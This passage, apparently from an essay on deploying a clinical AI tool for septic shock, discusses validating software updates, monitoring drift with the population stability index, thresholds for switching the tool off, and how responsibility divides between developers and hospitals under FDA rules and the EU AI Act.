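Testing repeated updates on the same patients makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the developers try 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developers should therefore reserve some unseen test patients for each release.

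They also need to compare each version with the one the trial tested, as well as with the previous version. If each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before it, accuracy could fall by five points over five updates without any update failing the check.

An update that changes the advice for only a few patients is difficult to evaluate. Suppose it reverses the recommendation for 3% of patients and the new advice raises their mortality by six percentage points. Overall mortality would rise by only 0.18 percentage points, too little for a trial or routine monitoring to detect. Doctors should review a sample of the reversed cases before release, though they will find clear mistakes more easily than small errors in predicted survival.

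The AI Act contains a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

### Monitoring and switching the tool off

Monitoring should begin with the inputs, because problems there show up soonest. One common measure is the population stability index,

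PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p),

where p is the share of patients in a category during development and q is the share now. By convention, a value above 0.25 signals a large shift. Suppose that during development the latest lactate was less than an hour old for 50% of patients, one to three hours old for 30% and older for 20%. After a change at the laboratory, the shares become 20%, 30% and 50%. The index is then 0.55, so staff should find out why results are arriving late.

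The index has to be calculated separately for each ward. If only one of ten equally busy wards had this problem, the index for the whole hospital would be 0.006, too low for anyone to notice the problem.

Blood pressure forecasts come next because staff can check them within hours. For each treatment strategy, the hospital should compare forecasts with outcomes separately at hours 1, 6 and 24, using patients whose care followed that strategy. If the 90% ranges are still reliable at hour 6, the chance that fewer than 84 of 100 patients have a blood pressure within their forecast range is only about 2%.

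Death is the most important outcome to monitor, but a rise in deaths takes a long time to detect. If a tool raised mortality from 27% to 37% at a hospital with 30 eligible patients a month, there would be about 33 deaths over three months instead of 24. An alarm set at 33 deaths would have little better than an even chance of going off. Hospitals should therefore pool their results. They should also keep withholding the tool's advice for a random share of patients, because the tool's effect on treatment distorts any other comparison.

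That comparison also takes time. If 20 hospitals of this size withheld the advice from 10% of patients, they would have 720 patients without it and 6,480 with it after a year. The difference in mortality would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so faster warnings have to come from other measurements. The thresholds below are examples, and the developer and hospitals should agree on the actual thresholds before release.

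| What to monitor | Investigate if | Switch off if |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The stability index exceeds 0.25 on any ward | A doctor sees a forecast based on the wrong patient or the wrong unit |
| Blood-pressure ranges at each horizon | Fewer than 84 of 100 patients fall within the 90% range | Fewer than 75 do |
| Treatments given | Fewer than 10% of eligible patients get fluid first | Too few recent patients got one of the treatments to check its forecasts |
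| Overrides | The rate halves or doubles within a month | Doctors miss more than a fifth of planted dangerous errors |
| Harm reports | Staff report any harm linked to the advice | The tool probably contributed to a death or serious injury |
| Withheld advice | Mortality is higher with the advice than without it | The difference crosses the agreed limit for harm |

A drop in overrides may mean that the tool has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. The only way to tell which is to plant errors in the tool's output and see whether doctors catch them.

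Strict thresholds have a drawback too, because they cause more false alarms. If a hospital checked 20 measurements a week and each had a 2% chance of a false alarm, it would investigate about 21 false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore alarms. This is why the table has separate thresholds for investigating and for switching off.

Switching the tool off should return it to silent running, so that developers can keep collecting data while doctors treat patients as they did before. Doctors need to keep a protocol for septic shock that works without the tool.

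### Who is responsible

The developer should be responsible for the intended use, the evidence for the treatment effects and each software version. It should also monitor results across hospitals, because no single hospital has enough patients to detect a moderate increase in deaths. The hospital should be responsible for what only it can see or control: whether its records feed the tool correctly, whether doctors have the training and time to review the advice, and whether staff report problems.

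Each side should name one person who is responsible for these duties. Any senior doctor on duty should also be able to switch the tool off without asking the developer, since a fault can appear at any hour.

The law already divides some of this work between manufacturers and hospitals. In the United States, a manufacturer generally must tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. A hospital has ten working days to report such a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor its use and suspend it if it appears to put patients at risk. Incident reports depend on someone suspecting the tool. Few doctors would suspect the tool when a patient dies of septic shock after receiving a plausible treatment, which is another reason to continue the withheld-advice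 comparison.

Responsibility becomes less clear when a hospital retrains the model on its own records. If this amounts to a substantial modification under the AI Act, the hospital takes on the developer's legal duties. The amended Act requires the original developer to give the hospital technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless the developer had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A small hospital would struggle to repeat the tests of treatment effects even with that help.

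Hospitals that build their own models raise the same problem. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Lighter rules could suit a model that predicts bed demand, but a septic shock planner built by a hospital would carry the same risk to patients as a commercial one, and the hospital would be checking its own work.
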